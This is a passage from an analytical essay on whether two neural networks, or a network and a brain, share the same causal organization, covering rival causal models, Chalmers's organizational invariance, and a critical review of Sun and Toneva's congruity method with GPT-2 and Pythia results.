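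This shows that two systems can fit the same model and still differ in how they represent its variable. It is less clear whether they also differ in organization. Two networks might both keep the full count but encode it differently. Alternatively, a network that needs only the remainder could store four values instead of 20, and its variable would then respond differently to interventions. Grant's swaps allow only rotations and changes of scale, so we can't tell from a failed transfer which of these happened.

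Unshared fits are evidence too, and leaving them out can mislead. Suppose that when two systems have exactly the same organization, tests disagree about a given model 10% of the time because of noise and imperfect searches, and that when the organizations differ, they disagree 50% of the time. In our example they disagree about both Q and R. If those results are independent, they multiply the odds by

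$$\left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{25}$$

The discriminating test raised the chance of a match from 10% to 67%, but taking Q and R into account lowers it to about 7%. This counts only against the claim that the two systems have the same organization throughout. The weaker claim that both systems run P, among other things, can still be true if they differ on Q and R.

### Hard tasks may leave few solutions

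The best argument for relying on a shared model is that capable systems may not be able to differ much. An easy task such as XOR has many solutions, but when a task is so hard that few networks of a given size can do it, any two that succeed are more likely to resemble each other. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins called this the contravariance principle in 2024, because the variety of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. Yamins and Nayebi have since proved a version of it.

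Two layers from different networks are weakly aligned if a linear formula plus a constant converts one layer's activity into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual units correspond one to one, apart from scale. The nonlinear step between layers rules out most of the mixing of units that weak alignment seems to allow. Suppose a layer of one network holds $x$ and $y$, and the corresponding layer of another holds $x + y$ and $x - y$. A linear formula converts either pair into the other. After ReLU, whose output bends at zero, the first network's values bend where $x$ or $y$ crosses zero, but the second network's bend where $x = -y$ or $x = y$, so no linear formula relates them. If the networks are also weakly aligned at the next layer, and that layer uses these units, the units must be strongly aligned.

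A unit counts as used only if the inputs push it across zero and the next layer uses its output. If a task requires a layer of 128 units to use at least 96 of them, and two networks are weakly aligned at that layer and the next, then at least 75% of the first network's units in that layer have a counterpart in the second. By a further theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, their units also match in the earlier layers, apart from exceptions that have zero probability for randomly chosen weights.

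The further theorem assumes that the networks are minimal, roughly meaning that they have no redundant units, and that training doesn't steer them towards the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi say testing both assumptions is a key task for future work. They see no immediate reason why training would favour the exceptions, and speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they use less energy. Minimality is the more doubtful assumption, since even a tiny XOR network can store the same variable in two places.

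If the assumptions held, the two systems should share more than P, because networks whose units match one for one should fit largely the same causal models, including Q and R. When system 1 fits Q and system 2 doesn't, either the systems don't match that closely or one of the tests gave a wrong result. The argument from hard tasks therefore gives the least support for shared organization in pairs where each system fits rivals the other doesn't, although it could explain why other pairs have no unshared rivals.

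### Same organization, same experience

Much of the interest in shared organization comes from the question of whether an AI system could be conscious. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers argues that if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences. He calls this the principle of organizational invariance. He uses a combinatorial-state automaton to describe functional organization, which consists of a system's components, their possible states and the rules that connect them, whatever the components are made of. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, because otherwise the principle would imply that a sleeping functional duplicate of you shares your waking experiences.

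Chalmers's main arguments imagine replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same local job. If the resulting system had no experiences, they either vanished suddenly when a single neuron was replaced or faded along the way. In the second case, someone halfway through would go on praising the bright red and yellow uniforms at a basketball game while experiencing something like pale pink, and would be wrong about their experience without any fault in their reasoning. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible, though he offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen replies that one can resist the argument by drawing on the idea that consciousness is vague. Mogensen also notes that the principle is only a conditional, so it would be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells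 to have the required organization.

Chalmers's principle applies only when the organization two systems share is fine enough to determine what each would do in any situation, and a shared coarse model doesn't meet that condition. In the brain, he thinks, the level of neurons is probably fine enough. He says that the brain's two hemispheres probably also realize a simple organization with two components. A machine with two interacting parts might share that organization, but nobody would infer that it had a person's experiences. The causal models in interpretability research usually cover one task. A model of carrying in addition might fit both a person and Llama, but it wouldn't determine how either would answer a question about anything else.

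Rival models also reveal a problem with the phrase "fine enough". P, Q and a bare table of inputs and outputs each determine everything our three-input system 1 does. Taken literally, the 1995 wording would let two systems qualify by sharing any one of these. Chalmers can't intend this, because he accepts elsewhere that two mentally different systems could behave alike. His 2012 paper is better worded, requiring a level fine enough to determine the *causation* of behaviour. P and Q describe that causation differently, so sharing P alone wouldn't obviously be enough.

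The replacement argument supports the stricter reading. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so the finished system and the original brain should fit all the same models at the level of neurons or above, including the rivals. The argument therefore gives us no reason to think that experience would stay the same if only P survived the replacement.

### What would it take to realize a brain's organization?

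*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, June 2026) tries to specify exactly when an artificial system has the organization that matters. Kanai and Ma accept Chalmers's principle in spirit, but argue that "the same organization" needs a definition that includes a system's internal mechanisms.

They begin by grouping the physical states of each system. As their conditions C1 and C2 require, the groups have to survive a renaming of the variables and show up in how the system responds to interventions. Physical processes must also carry the system from one group to the next, and the current group must determine the next one, given the inputs and any intervention. The artificial system realizes the brain's organization if we can then match states, inputs, interventions and measurements one to one between the two systems in a way that meets four conditions:

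- The artificial system really goes through the states in question. A stored map of the brain's connections doesn't.
- If an input or intervention takes the brain from one state to another, its counterpart takes the artificial system between the corresponding states.
- Corresponding interventions produce corresponding measurements, including in situations that never arise, and the parts responsible are at work in the actual run, not idle backups.
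- The match covers everything that belongs to the target organization, which may include the body or the environment.

Their example is a system with two internal bits, $x$ and $y$, that receives one input bit $u$ at each step. The next $x$ is the old $y$, the next $y$ is 1 if $x$ and $u$ differ and 0 otherwise, and the output is $x$. If both bits start at 0 and the input is 1 once and then 0 three times, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, counting the initial value. Three different machines can produce the right output for every input sequence up to some length. The first keeps $x$ and $y$ in two registers and updates them. The second is a feed-forward chain with a separate pair of parts for every time step. The third looks up the outputs in a table.

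If we hold $y$ at 1 in the original system, the output soon becomes 1 and stays there. In the first machine, we can do the same by holding one register. In the second, we have to set a different part for every step, because no single part plays the role of $y$ throughout. The table has no $y$ to hold, unless something in its physical organization stores and updates one. So only the first machine realizes the original's organization, even though all of them give the same outputs for the same inputs. Kanai and Ma leave open whether a lasting component like $y$ matters for consciousness.

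They then prove that if a conscious property depends only on organization of this kind, any system that realizes a brain's organization has that property too. They say that this follows almost immediately from the definitions, and that the substance of the argument is in those definitions and the assumption about consciousness. A second version covers approximate matches by assuming that small differences in organization make only small differences to experience.

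Whether sharing P meets these conditions depends on which interventions count. If they include changes to Q's variable in system 1, system 2 needs a counterpart for those changes and has none, so the two systems fail to match even though P fits both. If only interventions on P's variable count, the systems can match. Kanai and Ma want each system's own physical organization to settle which interventions count. But they acknowledge that one system may have several legitimate groupings at different levels of detail, and that they have no rule for choosing between them and no general method for finding the structure in a real system. In a companion paper, Ma and Kanai add that different criteria can pick out different levels in the same system.

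That choice can decide the verdict on an AI system. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical, from outward behaviour, through computation and internal causal structure, to the living organism and its environment. They combine the levels in a statistical model that gives more weight to evidence of fine-grained organization than to surface evidence. Under different assumptions about current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They warn that this range shows the model's sensitivity to its assumptions and isn't an empirical estimate. In their view, the finer levels fix the coarser ones, so systems that match at a fine level also match at coarser levels, but systems that match at a coarse level may still differ at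 finer ones.

### The brain's side of the comparison

The best argument against relying on a shared model is that we can rarely run the test in a brain that would give the shared fit much weight. That test, an interchange intervention, takes a few lines of code in an artificial network, but in a brain it would mean driving a whole population of neurons into a previously recorded pattern at the right moment while leaving the rest alone.

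Neuroscientists do intervene on brains. Ma and Kanai mention magnetic stimulation through the skull, lesions, and optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons. These experiments can show that a region matters for a task, and can rule out some explanations. But many of the rivals discussed so far are told apart by giving part of a network the value it would have had on another input, and stimulating or removing a brain region doesn't do that. In the small XOR networks, far more explanations fit when nobody intervened, so a brain that we can mostly only record from will fit many more rivals than a network we can edit. If an AI system fits two models and a brain fits 20, and each runs only one, equal weights give a chance of 1 in 40 that both run a particular model they share. This too is only an illustration, because the number of rivals for a real brain is unknown.

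Recordings of activity alone can make systems look more alike than they are. Grant compared recurrent networks and transformers that had learned to produce as many responses as there were items. The recurrent networks carry the count forward from step to step, while earlier work had found that the transformers recompute it at each step. Two standard measures, which compare recordings by which inputs each network treats as similar, suggested that their hidden states were fairly similar. But swapping activity between the networks mostly failed, as expected given their different methods.

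A partial remedy is to intervene only on the artificial network. Researchers have fed transformed brain recordings into a trained vision model to see whether the model can use them. This shows that the recordings contain usable information, but not that the brain uses it in the same way. Grant tested the difference by treating one of two artificial networks as a brain, so that the search could use its activity but not the effects of changing it. Maps trained only on transfers out of this network did poorly when used for transfers into it. Results improved when the search also optimized each altered state to resemble a recorded state in which the variables had the right values. But Grant could measure the improvement only because the stand-in for the brain was a network open to intervention. With a real brain, checking the result would still require stimulation, though perhaps less of it.

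Without such checks, anatomy can still provide some evidence. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that a system's physical details can be good evidence about its organization, even if other systems have the same organization without those details. They compare this to working out the rules of chess by watching a game. You can play chess with coconuts, but when the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, that is a clue that they all move in the same way. Similarly, if we saw from a brain's wiring that signals from B and C never meet until each has met the signal from A, we could reject Q for that brain without stimulating any neurons.

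## Can two systems be compared without choosing one explanation?

A causal model that fits two systems is weak evidence that they are organized alike if each system also fits models that the other doesn't. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to check whether two networks have the same interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is. By "interpretation" they mean a high-level causal model that explains a network. If a small network and a large one shared an interpretation, researchers could study the small one and apply the result to both.

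### Families of implementations

Sun and Toneva say that a network implements an interpretation if the interpretation fits the network under some permitted alignment map. Under their principle, two interpretations are equivalent when every network that implements either one also implements the other.

The principle addresses non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues found that one network can fit several interpretations, so examining a single network may not show whether two interpretations differ. Comparing the complete families of networks that implement them does. A network that fits both interpretations belongs to both families, but if another network fits only one, the families differ, and so do the interpretations.

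As a small example, suppose that only three of the earlier XOR networks exist and that we allow only linear maps. Each network has a hidden layer of three neurons, and the third neuron is idle in K and L.

| Network | Hidden state on 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | P |
| L | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | Q |
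| M | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | P and Q |

P's family is K and M, and Q's family is L and M. Anyone who tested only M would find that P and Q both fit it. But they are different interpretations, because P fits K and Q doesn't.

Sun and Toneva also measure how far apart two families are. For every network in either family, we find the distance to the nearest network in the other family, and the largest of these distances is the distance between the families. Suppose the distance between two networks is the number of the 12 activations in the table that differ. K and L are then 4 apart, and M is 3 from each of them. M is in both families, so its distance to the other family is 0. M is the nearest network to K in Q's family and the nearest to L in P's family, so both of those distances are 3. The families are therefore 3 apart, whereas the families of equivalent interpretations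 would be 0 apart.

Under this principle, relabelling can't change the result, as it could when we counted candidate models. A relabelled copy of P fits exactly the same networks as P, so it counts as the same interpretation.

However, the principle compares interpretations, and we wanted to compare two systems. M belongs to both families, and comparing the families doesn't tell us whether M runs P, Q or both.

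### The congruity algorithm

To compare systems, Sun and Toneva make altered copies of each network, changing only parts that don't matter to the task. They reason that such changes shouldn't affect the network's interpretation, so each copy is another implementation of the same interpretation. If two networks share an interpretation, suitable changes to one should make its activity resemble the other's.

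1. Find parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and alter them to make variants.
2. Take two variants of network 1 and one of network 2, and record their internal activity on the same inputs.
3. Check whether the first variant of network 1 is closer to the second than it is to the variant of network 2.
4. Do the same with the two networks' roles exchanged, and repeat the whole procedure with new variants.

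The distance between two sets of recorded activity, $H_1$ and $H_2$, is

$$d_{\text{repr}} = \max\Big( \min_{A} \lVert A H_1 - H_2 \rVert,\ \min_{B} \lVert H_1 - B H_2 \rVert \Big)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are linear maps that may rotate or shrink the activity but not stretch it. We find the best map in each direction and keep the larger error.

Let $p_1$ be the share of rounds in which network 1's variants are closer to each other than to network 2's variant, and let $p_2$ be the same share with the roles exchanged. The score, called congruity, is

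$$1 - \lvert p_1 + p_2 - 1 \rvert$$

The score is 1 if both sets of variants come from the same family, because each comparison is equally likely to go either way. It is 0 if the two families are far apart, because a network's variants are then always closer to each other than to the other network's.

| Variants | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drawn from one family | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
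| Two families far apart | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Network 1's nearly identical, network 2's scattered around them | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows a flaw in the formula. Suppose network 1's variants are less than 1 apart, and every variant of network 2 is at a distance of 1 from network 1's variants but 1.4 from every other variant of network 2. Network 1's variants are then always closer to each other than to network 2's, while network 2's variants are never closer to each other than to network 1's. The two shares add up to 1, so the networks get a perfect score, even though no variant of one resembles a variant of the other as closely as network 1's variants resemble each other. This could happen when one network has few unused parts, or when one interpretation's family is a small part of the other's. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would reveal the problem.

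Comparing M with an exact copy of itself also gives an odd result, at the other extreme. M uses all three of its neurons, so it has no unused parts to alter and all its variants are identical. Every distance is therefore 0. The algorithm counts a tie as "closer", so both shares are 1 and the congruity is 0. Real networks have plenty of unused parts, but the example shows how much the score depends on the variants.

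### Six ways to check a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tested the algorithm on a case where they knew the answer. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first. One of these then checks that the gaps between neighbours are all equal, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with a count of how many numbers in the list are smaller, then checks whether any count appears twice. For a list of three, (3, 1, 2) becomes (2, 0, 1), which has no repeats, while (1, 2, 2) becomes (0, 1, 1), which repeats 1.

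They wrote each algorithm in RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers compute, and turned the program into a working transformer. They then trained 100 other transformers per algorithm to respond to interchange interventions as the original transformer did. These had two to six layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would hardly distinguish them.

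Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. Sun and Toneva therefore suggest that congruity could serve as a graded measure, with intermediate scores for algorithms that share a general approach. This would be useful for comparing two systems that agree on only some steps, although the score wouldn't identify those steps. If the 0.43 average includes each sorting algorithm's comparison with itself, and those four comparisons score close to 1, the average between different sorting algorithms is only about 0.24.

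This is good evidence that the method can separate algorithms even when networks with the same algorithm differ greatly in size. But Sun and Toneva trained each of these 600 networks separately to fit a known algorithm, which gives a much wider sample of that algorithm's family than altering a network's unused parts would. When nobody knows a network's algorithm, they have to alter the network itself, and this experiment doesn't test whether that works as well.

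### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva did have to alter the networks in the next experiment, on the indirect object task. They compared two GPT-2 models with several Pythia models, ranging from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had identified the attention heads that matter for the task in each model. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the other heads' outputs with the outputs those same heads produced on a sentence with the two names swapped. They compared activity on 200 sentences. The average congruity was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

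This agrees with the earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in the two GPT-2 models and a somewhat different one in Pythia. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference. Both families have copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words already in the text. These heads do harm in the original GPT-2 circuit because they suppress the correct name, but they help in Pythia because they suppress the wrong one.

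Whether that counts as two algorithms depends on how detailed the causal model is. In both families, some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one, so a coarse causal model would fit both. A more detailed one would also distinguish between models within the Pythia family. Tigges and colleagues found that the larger Pythia models' circuits have duplicate-token heads, which help detect the repeated name, but the 160-million-parameter model's circuit does not. Sun and Toneva nevertheless conclude that, on this task, interpreting the 160-million-parameter model is enough to understand the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Someone who interpreted only the smaller model would miss the larger model's duplicate-token heads.

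The score between families could also be low for reasons unrelated to how the models handle names. Tigges and colleagues note that the Pythia models share their architecture and training setup, and GPT-2 had different training data. These factors could make activity more similar within a family than between families. To rule this out, one would need two models from the same family with different algorithms, or two from different families with the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva also can't explain two exceptions to the pattern, the higher congruity between Pythia's 160-million-parameter model and GPT-2 Medium, and between Pythia's 410-million-parameter model and GPT-2 Small.

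Pythia could supply better variants than the altered copies. Tigges and colleagues followed the 160-million-parameter model through training and found that the overall algorithm stayed the same even as individual heads stopped performing their functions and other heads took them over. One of the main name-copying heads lost that role after about 30 billion words and word fragments of training. Saved versions of the model from different stages therefore implement the same algorithm with different heads. We can't get such variants by altering only the heads outside the circuit.

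In a last experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word of ordinary text with how it names a word's part of speech after seeing examples. They expected the two tasks to be most alike where the next word depends mainly on grammar. Congruity was 0.48 over all predicted words and punctuation. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, but no higher for articles and prepositions. This pattern is plausible, but the 0.48 baseline is hard to interpret because a given congruity score has no fixed meaning across experiments. Next-word prediction scored higher against the part-of-speech task than the sorting algorithms averaged among themselves, possibly because both tasks ran on the same network.

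### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds on how far apart two interpretations can be, given how similar two networks' activity is. The bounds depend on interpretive compression, which is the largest distance between any two implementations of one interpretation. In our small example, P and Q each have a compression of 3. If an interpretation describes a network completely and we allow only one map, that network is its only implementation and the compression is 0. A bare table of inputs and outputs has the greatest compression, because it fits every network with the right behaviour. If we allow any map, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that detailed algorithms also fit nearly every such network, so their compression is similarly large.

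The upper bound is

$$d(A_1, A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{slack}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two interpretations, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are their compressions, and the slack allows for differences between the networks' outputs and for imperfect recordings. So two networks with similar activity have similar interpretations, provided that each interpretation's implementations are also close together. That condition does much of the work. If we compare M with itself, its activity matches perfectly, but one researcher may have interpreted it with P and another with Q. Even with no slack, the bound guarantees only that the two interpretations are within 3 + 3 = 6 of each other. They are in fact 3 apart.

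To use the bound, we need to know the compressions. Sun and Toneva prove that we can estimate an interpretation's compression from enough random interventions, as long as the interventions can reach every implementation. In our example, altering unused parts doesn't meet this condition, because no such change turns M into K.

The lower bound, by contrast, is meant to show that two interpretations differ by giving a minimum distance between them. It equals the distance in activity minus another slack term, all divided by a factor that reflects how strongly activity responds to changes in the circuit. However, a lemma in the same paper proves, under the same assumptions, that the distance in activity never exceeds this slack term. The lower bound is therefore never above zero, so it can't show that any two interpretations differ.

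This happens because the theorems assume that a linear map can predict each layer's activity from the network's output, up to an error that counts towards the slack. Two networks with similar outputs must then have similar activity, to within the slack. That error can be large, as in the XOR network K, which gives the same output on 00 and 11 but has hidden states (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), so no map from the output can predict both. Sun and Toneva describe similar activity as necessary and sufficient for equivalent interpretations, but the proofs don't establish that dissimilar activity means different interpretations. Only the experiments support that inference.

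### When activity misleads

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives independent reasons to doubt the inference. It studies networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them. If we apply any invertible linear map to the hidden layer and undo it in the output weights, the network's output doesn't change. A hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights keep it from affecting the output. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to make the hidden activity for a set of items form the shape of an elephant, in a network that still placed the items correctly in a hierarchy.

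Sun and Toneva's distance allows for some of this, because it ignores rotations. It still treats two networks as different when the activity of one is twice as large as that of the other, because their maps can't stretch. It also treats them as different when one keeps irrelevant information that the other discards, because no linear map can restore discarded information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that such differences are to be expected, because two networks can both preserve everything a task requires and still discard different information that the task doesn't require.

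Similar activity can also be misleading, because two systems can use it to compute different functions. M computes XOR by testing whether $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ exceeds 0.5. If we change the 2 to a 1, the network computes A OR B, but its hidden activity stays the same on every input. We would notice the different output here, but inside a larger network, two later layers could use the same activity in different ways and we might not notice.

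The variants partly answer these objections. Congruity requires only that the activity of two networks differ no more than that of each network's own variants. If the variants included all the harmless differences that Braun and colleagues describe, those differences would no longer count against a match. Changing heads outside the circuit produces only some of them. Braun and colleagues also found that hidden activity can vary much less in networks whose output withstands noise in their weights, so comparisons of activity should be more trustworthy for those networks. Good performance on noisy or new inputs doesn't provide the same assurance.

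Grant's swaps between networks test behaviour, whereas Sun and Toneva intervene only to make variants. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares weights rather than recorded activity, for a class of networks whose computation can be described exactly with algebra. Its measure can detect mechanisms that ordinary inputs never trigger, such as a hidden backdoor. But it tests whether two networks compute the same function on all inputs, which they can do by different steps.

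### Which changes preserve an interpretation?

Measuring congruity also requires deciding which parts of a network are unimportant. Sun and Toneva point out that they don't need the smallest circuit, which would be hard to find, and that existing methods can quickly identify parts whose removal makes no difference. But when a network contains two circuits that each suffice for the task, either can be judged unimportant because the other still performs the task. The variants we get, and possibly the score, depend on which circuit we keep and which we alter.

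A useful comparison also has to fix the level of detail and limit the maps between networks. Sun and Toneva prove that if we may choose any level, every two networks with the same behaviour share an interpretation, which is just the table of inputs and outputs. They also prove that, with unrestricted maps, we can translate any network that has an unused part into any other such network with the same behaviour. In their algorithm, the level depends entirely on which changes the researcher makes to produce variants.

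For the two systems in the previous section, where P and Q fit system 1 and P and R fit system 2, the result depends on which networks we count as variants. If we count any network that P fits as a variant of either system, both systems have the same family. Their congruity is then 1, provided we sample the family in the same way for each. If a variant must instead keep every model that fits the original, the two families differ, because Q doesn't fit system 2 and so system 2 is not a variant of system 1. Neither answer is a mistake, because the first rule tests whether the systems share P and the second tests whether they share every model that fits them.

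Altering only unused parts is close to the second rule, because it leaves the working parts, and every model that fits them, unchanged. Unshared rival models can lower the score even if nobody has thought of them, which is an advantage over looking for one shared model. A researcher doesn't have to name P, Q or R, or decide which of them system 1 runs. But both systems may run P even if the score is low, and a high score doesn't identify what they share. Anyone interested in P in particular, perhaps because a theory of consciousness mentions it, still has to justify a rule that keeps P and lets Q and R vary.

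Even making the variants is hard with a brain, because we would have to alter neurons that don't matter to a task and record from the rest. Recordings from several people might serve as variants instead, since their brains differ in many small ways, but we would have to assume that they all do the task in the same way.
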